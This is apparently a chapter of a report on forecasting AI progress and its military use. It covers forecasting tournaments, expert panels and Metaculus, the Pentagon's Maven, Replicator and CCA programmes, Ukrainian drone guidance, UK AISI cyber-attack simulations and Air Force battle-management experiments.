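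Nearly all the questions in the IARPA tournament closed within about a year, and each had a clear resolution criterion. For many, the safest answer was that little would change before the deadline. The tournament did not test forecasts for twenty years ahead, or forecasts of quantities that double every few months. Its questions were fairly similar to asking how many combat drones an air force will order next year, but not to asking when AGI will arrive.

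### Scored forecasts about AI

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind, with prize money for accurate predictions of the best scores on four AI benchmarks at the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
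| MMLU (expert knowledge) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that an attacker has altered | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasts were far too low on mathematics, somewhat too low on expert knowledge, about right on video and slightly too high on altered images. Google published the mathematics result in the last days of June, so the forecasters would have looked much more accurate if the deadline had been earlier. Even so, forecasters with money at stake failed to predict a very large improvement less than a year ahead.

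The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Over four months, the participants answered questions about threats to humanity, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*). They made their last forecasts at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

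One question was about whether AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest mathematics contest for school students. AI systems did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the tournament's AI specialists 8.6%, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

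One such miss is weak evidence, but the participants had also forecast scores on three language and mathematics benchmarks. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of only 7% to 20% to the scores that AI systems went on to reach, and specialists had assigned 21% to 44%. The four misses are not fully independent, because all of them largely reflect language models improving faster than almost everyone expected. They still show that people with good records in geopolitical forecasting made large errors about AI. A likely reason is that superforecasters start from the base rate and adjust cautiously. This works well for coups and elections, where most years resemble the last, but badly for something that improves exponentially.

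The groups still disagreed after months of argument. For one question, the organisers let Nick Bostrom judge whether AGI existed. The superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he would say it did by 2050, while the AI specialists gave 46%, although only five of them answered.

### A panel that reports every month

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. Computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry answer questions every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel forecast AGI, which the institute defined as a commercially available system that

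- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

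The 2050 figure assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but people who quote it often omit that condition. If there is a 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which on these figures is around 2057. AI Impacts' HLMI should come later than the panel's AGI, because it covers physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, but its survey gives an earlier date, 2042. The two surveys asked different experts and used different answer formats, and these differences evidently affected the dates more than the definitions did.

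Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October poll with a different sample and definition, in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said that AGI is already here. The news site Cybernews ran the poll and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person.

Resolving a question by the panel's own opinion avoids a dispute over who decides the outcome, but the forecasts are easy to misread. For another question, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% to choose "rapid", and the institute at first reported such answers as probabilities, a mistake discussed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. If a quarter of the panel were certain to choose "rapid" whatever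 happened, the correct answer would be 25%, even if the chance of rapid progress were close to zero. The institute has since corrected its wording.

The panel is most useful for its near-term forecasts, which people can soon check. In the same survey, it forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate for the end of 2026. The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

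The recent trend already suggested faster progress than the forecasters predicted. Reaching 3.4 hours by December required a doubling time of about seven months, but recent models had been doubling their horizons about every four months, a pace that would turn 1.5 hours into more than six by the end of the year. The median expert expected an eight-hour horizon in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. Starting from Claude Mythos Preview's level, even a 196-day doubling time would lead to eight hours in early 2027. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but no slowdown had appeared by May.

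The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that the institute's median expert substantially underestimates progress. An earlier forecasting round included a forecast of scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems.

Superforecasters seem to learn from such errors. In 2022 they were much more sceptical than the AI specialists, and in a pilot study described by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) they still gave only an 8% chance that six years of AI progress would soon be compressed into two, against 20% from experts in AI forecasting. By spring 2026 their forecast dates were slightly earlier than those of the panel's experts. Among people who had answered the same question nine months before, superforecasters had also raised their estimates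 of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts. The comparison with 2022 is loose, because the new panel's experts include economists and policy researchers, but the IARPA tournament would lead one to expect superforecasters to revise their forecasts quickly.

### Metaculus dates have moved both ways

Monthly surveys still update more slowly than Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a forecast and revise it at any time. For its main AGI question, forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

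They present this as part of a consistent shift towards earlier dates across independent methods, which they think strengthens the signal. The comparison with 2020 is sound, but the date did not move steadily earlier. In a footnote they put the same kind of Metaculus forecast at five years from 2025, or about 2030, so by their own figures the date moved about three years later within roughly a year. By late July 2026 it had moved slightly earlier again, to October 2032. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

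The methods are not very independent either. Metaculus forecasters can read the surveys, survey respondents use the same chatbots as everyone else, and the AI Futures Project builds on METR's measurements. One impressive new model can move all the forecast dates together without anyone having learned anything separately. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, finds that five groups of forecasters had all moved to earlier dates. It judges none of them especially reliable and concludes only that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion.

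Metaculus has a good calibration record on questions that have closed, but most of those covered short periods. Its users may wait years to learn how accurate their AGI forecasts were. The forecast date for AGI has also moved by three years and then back, so the latest one is a poor basis for planning.

### Do experts always underestimate AI?

VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems publishable in top journals. Less than three years later, GPT-6 Astra had solved the last open problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Solving set problems is different from writing publishable proofs, but 2045 now looks very late. Some people conclude from recent misses that experts always underestimate AI and that planners should bring every expert date forward.

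Experts have also often predicted progress too early. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals still train them. Researchers in AI Impacts' first survey expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about six years, but none could in 2022.

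Forecasts from larger samples have probably been too optimistic as well. The people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2018 thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do and would be able to automate 40% in five years. Nobody has measured the share for 2023, but 40% is hard to believe because so much paid work is manual. Steinhardt's forecasters overestimated progress on recognizing altered images, and the AI Futures Project overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025.

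The recent underestimates mostly concern test scores in language, mathematics and programming, while the overestimates more often concern physical work, reliability under attack and practical use. Kott and Perconti's military forecasters were also better on information technology than on physical systems, although they made different errors. Experts' misjudgements of mathematics benchmarks therefore do not give a defence ministry good reason to bring forward its forecasts for drones and logistics.

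### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* introduces an October 2025 update to ForecastBench, which scores language models' forecasts of real events. The events have not yet happened when the models make their forecasts, so the answers cannot be in the training data. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model had 0.101, where lower is better. The institute extended the trend and estimated that models would catch up around the end of 2026. The statistician Nate Silver had predicted that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two.

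One reader objected that the institute had compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats most of its members, so the models may have been closer to a typical superforecaster than the scores suggest.

AI systems have also done well against individual forecasters in the Metaculus Cup, a contest that lasts a few months and asks mainly about current events. A system from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system won the Cup in 2026. Winning one contest takes luck as well as skill, and the superforecasters had also excelled at short-term questions like these before they misjudged AI. Cheap automated forecasts could still help a government that needs thousands of them updated every day.

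AI systems' answers to long-range questions may only repeat what people have written. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The 10% in the title is also the median that AI researchers gave in December 2024. The models learned from text that includes years of debate about such surveys, so their agreement with the researchers adds little to the human answers.

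## How does general AI capability become military capability?

Trend lines, compute models and expert surveys mostly predict when an AI system will first be able to do something. Before an armed force can use that ability against an opponent, it has to adapt the system to its own data, networks and weapons, test and buy it, build enough of it, and train people to fight with it. Better software speeds up some of this work but hardly affects the rest.

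*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as his main example and considers them one of the hardest cases.

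### From a model to a unit that can use it

A model trained on public text and images needs military data before it can do much military work. In 2024 the manager of an Army project to supply AI to other programmes said the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. Waymo's latest dataset for driverless cars covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where the cars will operate, and nobody has anything comparable for a battlefield. AI can help label old recordings, but it can't make up for data that was never collected.

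Hardware and communications also limit military use. A small drone has to carry its own computer and battery, while a chatbot runs in a data centre. According to Steckler, the best object-detection models that fit on a drone's computer perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. He thinks that large aircraft such as the Air Force's CCAs can soon carry enough computing power for capable autonomy, but that small, cheap drones still need significant breakthroughs. Classified work also has to run on separate networks, where adding a new model takes a lot of engineering.

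The system then has to work against an enemy who is trying to stop it. Software helps a good deal against jamming, because a drone that can navigate and follow a target by itself doesn't need a radio link. Deception is harder to counter, because the enemy can keep changing the trick. For example, US Marines once got past an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and disguising themselves as trees.

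The remaining steps depend less on the quality of the model. In the table, the procurement figure comes from Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) and the rest from Steckler. FPV (first-person-view) drones are small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera.

| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | US Navy's Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, from first flight (2013) to clearance for operations (2019) | 6 years |
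| Testing | Approval of a new drone in Ukraine | 1–2 years before 2022, now as little as 2 weeks |
| Procurement | Pentagon software, from a call for proposals to permission to run on military networks | up to 18 months |
| Production | LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone, from contract to combat | under 1 year |
| Training | FPV pilot in Ukraine, until minimally effective | about 3 months |
| Training and delivery | F-16s for Ukraine, from US agreement (May 2023) to first arrivals (August 2024) | 15 months |
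| Doctrine and organisation | US Army's attempt to team Apache helicopters with Shadow drones (2014–2025) | 11 years, then abandoned |

AI can shorten parts of this. The Pentagon is trying it for drafting contracts and speeding up software security approvals. Simulators can replace some test flights, and more capable drones would probably require less of their pilots. But speeding up one step can leave most of the delay in place. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference in September 2026 that choosing a vendor now takes days instead of months. The whole path to approval can still take 18 months.

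Software helps least with production. American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in the United States "literally 100 times more expensive". Doctrine, the agreed way forces fight, is also slow to change. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing a finished AI software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, which the Navy had not done enough to resolve.

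Steckler expects that a major war would quickly remove most political and bureaucratic obstacles but wear down cultural resistance more slowly. It would also speed up testing. It would not supply the batteries, motors and simple chips that the country can't yet make, and it might end before units learned to use what they received.

In each of the following cases, it matters whether the evidence concerns a system's use, its performance (how well it does its task) or its effect on the opponent. A heavily used system may work poorly, and even one that works well may not change the outcome of a war.

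### Air combat since 2020

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | AI programs go undefeated against a human pilot in simulated dogfights |
| December 2022 | AI flies the X-62A, a modified F-16, in 12 tests against simulated opponents |
| September 2023 | The X-62A dogfights an F-16 with a human pilot |
| August 2025 | The first CCA makes its first flight |
| June 2026 | The Air Force orders CCAs into production |
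| July 2026 | A CCA fires a missile at a simulated target |
| About 2030 | Planned operational capability |

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, ran the 2020 contest and helped to run the flights that followed. The X-62A made 21 flights for the project between December 2022 and September 2023 (DefenseScoop, 2024). Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place, reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over those flights, and that the AI flew its first dogfight against a human less than a year after it was installed.

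That speed was possible because the aircraft already existed and people could take over if the AI failed. Two pilots sat in the cockpit, and Defense News (2024) reports that they never had to take control. The AI flew safely within 2,000 feet of another jet at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The flights are good evidence of how the AI performs in planned, non-lethal trials against a single opponent, but they are no evidence that it would have an effect in war.

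The CCA is a separate programme, and its first missile test involved a different kind of fight. Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026) describes how Anduril's software received target data and a human operator then authorised the shot. If the Air Force keeps to its plan, about ten years will separate the simulated dogfights from an operational uncrewed combat aircraft, and a person will still decide when that aircraft fires. The AI learned to fly a real jet within about two years of the 2020 result, but a prediction that autonomous dogfighters would be in service within five years would have been wrong.

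### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The military introduced Maven's algorithms in Iraq, Syria and Somalia that December, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars.

Wide use took much longer. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its staff protested, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, intelligence and the positions of friendly forces on one map and lets the user choose a weapon for each target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates from Palantir's claims that the number of users rose from 20,000 in May 2025 to roughly 80,000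 about a year later. In March 2026, nine years after the project began, the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a formal budget programme by the end of the fiscal year.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An official at the agency that ran much of Maven credited image recognition with raising the number of targets the military could process each day from under 100 to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000.

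On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Maven could reportedly process 5,000 targets a day, more than ten times as many, so after the first day something else must have limited the campaign, such as aircraft, munitions or the supply of targets worth hitting. Stanley has said the war showed that operations need to be planned around a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by July the American commander had told Washington that his list of targets was "mostly exhausted".

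Published figures on Maven in the war mostly measure how much it was used. Activity on classified networks rose 89% from one month to the next, according to Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, but the Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what it produced. The system's role is also disputed. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that the military used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets for the first day. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, says that people draw up the target lists "independent of AI", and that AI then helps to decide when to strike and with what.

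Evidence about performance is mixed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that an Air Force general credits AI with cutting the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time. On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Former military officials blamed outdated information that people had fed into Maven, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation. If the officials are right, better image recognition might not have prevented the strike, and faster targeting left less time to notice the mistake.

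The effect on the war is harder still to judge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, says they achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers, and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively under blockade. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Even so, the campaign might have gone worse without Maven. A forecaster who correctly predicted the thousand strikes in a day could still have been wrong about how the war would go.

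The oldest evidence has a similar problem. Shabibi finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven arrived there and finds no sign that Maven reduced it. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the rise.

### Replicator

The Pentagon's Replicator programme is unusually easy to assess because its target was public. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced that it aimed to deliver "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small drones that crash into their targets and cost roughly $100,000 each, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

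Lack of AI progress doesn't explain the shortfall, because the Switchblade already existed and language models improved enormously over those two years. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key cause. The programme had no budget line of its own and used money from the armed services, which insisted on their existing contracts. A committee drawn from the services chose the drones, and some of its members may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose well. One office then managed the Switchblade as an aircraft while another managed it as a munition. Weak American manufacturing also held the programme back.

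Even if Replicator had delivered its thousands of systems on time, that would have shown only that it could supply them, not how well they performed or what effect they had. The Switchblade had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, and Replicator gave units no new doctrine for using what they received.

LUCAS shows that the Pentagon can move faster. Its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as 15 employees. It won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and the drone was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. The company had copied an Iranian design that was already in mass use, so it knew the idea worked. As with the CCA, a forecast for the next American drone depends heavily on which programme serves as the base rate. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports a plan to buy 200,000 small attack drones by 2027 for $1.1 billion,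 or $5,500 each. The plan will be a large test of the Pentagon's speed, but weapons programmes have a record of optimism, which is a reason to discount the official date somewhat.

### Drone guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine's experience looks like the opposite of Replicator's. Jamming often cuts the radio link in the last part of an FPV drone's flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone keeps steering towards it if the link fails. One Ukrainian company sells a terminal guidance module for $300. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS study in which AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%.

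A rough calculation shows why units would want this. If a drone costs $700 and 15% of drones arrive, each arrival takes about 6.7 drones and costs about $4,700. If the module raises the price to $1,000 and the arrival rate to 75%, each arrival takes about 1.3 drones and costs about $1,300. Each arrival also takes a fifth as many flights, which matters when pilots are scarce.

These figures measure only part of performance. Reaching a target is easier than destroying it, and the precision of the strikes remains low. The software also depends on someone finding the target. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. Even with autonomy, every drone still needs at least one pilot, and Ukraine trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

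AI's effect on the war is hard to isolate. Drones have changed the front line, but most depend mainly on their pilots. Some units avoid jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable back to the pilot.

Terminal guidance spread quickly partly because Ukraine already had the rest of the system. Its factories were producing hundreds of thousands of drones a month, and its pilots knew how to fly them. A failed module also cost little. Asked about the risk of bad equipment, one soldier told Steckler that they "simply stop using it", which the Pentagon can't do with a fighter jet.

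### Office software and combat missions

AI has spread fastest in the Pentagon's offices, where the computers, networks and users were already in place. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes Michael as saying that the number of AI users had grown from 80,000 in December to 1.5 million by June. Smith said in May that the same rise had taken a year. The growth therefore took either six months or twelve, depending on when the Pentagon counted 80,000 users.

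By June about 43% of the department's 3.5 million people were users. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*, reports 1.7 million users at the end of August but puts the workforce at 3 million. That makes the share 57%, but it would be 49% with the June workforce figure. More than half of the apparent rise in the share therefore comes from using a smaller workforce figure.

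Most of this work is unclassified and involves documents. Michael's example was a yearly report to Congress that would take 200 hours of staff time and now takes five. If that is typical, the saving is large, but *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) found that the quality of the results remained an open question. Michael himself distinguished these users from "the warfighters in Central Command". An armed force may benefit from faster paperwork, but the number of people using a chatbot is poor evidence of how well the force can fight an opponent.

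Results in missions have come more slowly and less evenly. Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today*, says that automatic target recognition has "really earned its place". But he says suppliers keep overpromising automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today". The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August.

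### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can turn a series of steps into one probability by multiplying conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step if all the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that

- there is a 0.7 chance that someone demonstrates a new capability by a certain date
- if so, there is a 0.5 chance that it passes military testing
- if it passes, there is a 0.4 chance that the armed forces buy it at scale
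- if they buy it, there is a 0.6 chance that they train units to use it.

The chance of all four is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.084, or 8.4%, even though each step looks reasonably likely on its own. We can learn little about the whole chain from a forecast of general AI alone. Someone who became certain that the demonstration would happen should raise the result only from 8.4% to 12%, unless the news also changed the later probabilities.

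The most common mistake is to estimate each step separately and overlook that one cause can affect them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a national emergency, in which every step has a 0.9 chance of success, and an 80% chance of peacetime, in which each step is less likely to succeed. The peacetime probabilities below keep the averages equal to the original four.

| Step | Average | Emergency | Peacetime |
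|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Passes testing | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Bought at scale | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.275 |
| Units trained | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.525 |
| Product of the four | 8.4% | 65.6% | 3.8% |

The true chance is 0.2 × 65.6% + 0.8 × 3.8%, or about 16%, which is nearly twice what the averages give. The multiplication rule still holds, but the averages are the wrong inputs. If a capability has already passed testing and been bought at scale, an emergency is probably under way, so the chance that units will train with it is about 79%, not 60%. Steckler's account of how war removes several obstacles at once suggests that such correlation is common.

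Chains also give too low a result when a step can be skipped. Ukraine, for example, often tests drones by using them in combat. If there is a 30% chance that an army will go ahead with a system that hasn't passed its tests, the second probability rises from 0.5 to 0.65 and the result to 10.9%. There may also be other ways to reach the same goal. Fibre-optic cable and terminal guidance, for instance, both protect a drone from jamming. If three independent projects each have an 8.4% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.916³, or 23%. In practice the three would not be independent, because they would compete for the same money, testers and factories.

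The number of steps can also distort the forecast. Many people hesitate to call any single step more than 80% likely, so almost any project can look unlikely to succeed if a forecaster divides it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, but if the right figure for each step was 90%, the answer should have been 35%.

Leaving out dates causes errors in the other direction. If 0.7 is the chance of a demonstration by 2030, the chance of trained units by 2030 is lower than 8.4%, because a demonstration in late 2029 would leave almost no time for testing, purchase and training. A forecast for 2030 needs a deadline at every step. It would also need a fifth number for the effect on an opponent, which the war in Iran shows is hard to estimate even afterwards.

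## Can military AI performance be measured and a rival's estimated?

Forecasts of general AI rely on public series of results, such as METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index. Military AI has no comparable series, partly because of secrecy. A company publishes a good benchmark score to attract customers, but an armed force that published its test results would show the enemy where its systems fail.

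Armed forces also repeat few of their tests. METR scores each model on hundreds of attempts, but the AI-flown X-62A made only 21 flights, and engineers kept changing its software between them. Even if 21 identical trials had all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level.

Opponents also adapt, unlike benchmark questions. If the share of drones that reach their targets falls from 75% to 50%, the cause may be better enemy jammers rather than worse software. The share depends on both sides, so tracking it over time doesn't show how much either side has improved.

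Military AI performance has no agreed unit of measurement. METR can express very different tasks in hours of human work, but military measures such as targets processed per day, drones that arrive and objects identified correctly each describe only one function. Nobody knows how many extra targets a day would make up for more mistakes in identifying them.

### Cyber operations, the best-measured case

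These problems are smallest in cyber operations. Testers can copy a computer network exactly, run the same attack many times for little money and see clearly whether it succeeded. The AI model they test is also close to what a real attacker would use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, has published results for successive models on one simulated attack.

The simulation, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a foothold inside the network to full control of it, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete attack by an AI model, in April 2026. The table shows results from before and after that attack, with up to 100 million tokens for each attempt.

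| Model | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, first result | not given | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, later result | not given | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | not given | 6 of 10 |

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the earlier GPT-5.5 result. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as large as 3 successes against 6 would still appear more than a third of the time. However, the newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before.

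The AI Security Institute (AISI) also measures time horizons on shorter cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. At those rates, time horizons would grow 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any single model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend implied, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were the start of a faster trend.

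The cyber horizon has the same measurement problems as METR's. Only six tasks take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but the results understate what each can do. METR's software results imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months, which lends the trend some support, although many of the same models appear in both series.

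### A test that lasted one round

AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

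Even in the best-measured field, then, the test's designers misjudged how long it would last. But the models took a somewhat easier test than the one the designers had made their forecast for. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave both Astra models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials.

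Both Astra models had a success rate of 100%, but their costs differed. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Tracking the cost of the same attack could therefore extend the series after success rates stop being useful. Tracking time could also work if everyone reports the same statistic. The five hours reported in headlines was the fastest run, and the median was about 15 hours.

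The simulations omit much of what makes a real attack difficult. They have no human defenders, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access that a real attacker would have to gain. AISI also switched off the safeguards against misuse that the public versions of the Astra models have. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026), Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

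AISI's tests end when the model controls the network. A military cyber unit would still have to keep that control secret until commanders wanted to use it, and someone would have to judge how losing the network would affect the enemy's forces. AISI plans simulations with active defenders, which would measure performance more realistically but would not measure the effect on a war.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

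The US Air Force has published some results from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a test much closer to combat decisions. It ran three two-week DASH experiments in 2025. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked through simulated battles with and without AI tools that programmers were still developing.

The July experiment, DASH 2, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six company teams and one Air Force team watched crews do this unaided, wrote software to help them and tested it in 45-minute simulations. The final demonstrations compared crews using the software with crews working without it.

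Accounts of the Air Force's battle management experiment agree that the AI software was faster than people, but their figures vary widely. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people did. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, says it was 16 times faster. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Robert Claude, a Space Force general who took part, compares roughly eight seconds for the software with 16 minutes for the crew, which makes it 120 times faster, and says it offered ten options to the crew's three. The officials may have been describing different tools or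 stages of the experiment.

More options are useful only if people can evaluate them. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes for one problem, three times as long as the unaided crews took in the general's account. The tools ranked their suggestions, so a crew might check only the first few, but then the quality of the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

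Ohlund said the software made errors about as often as people did. One company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time, and he thought a single correction would have raised this above 90%. The general was more cautious because some suggestions would not have worked. He gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

DASH 3, in September, moved on to planning whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports these results:

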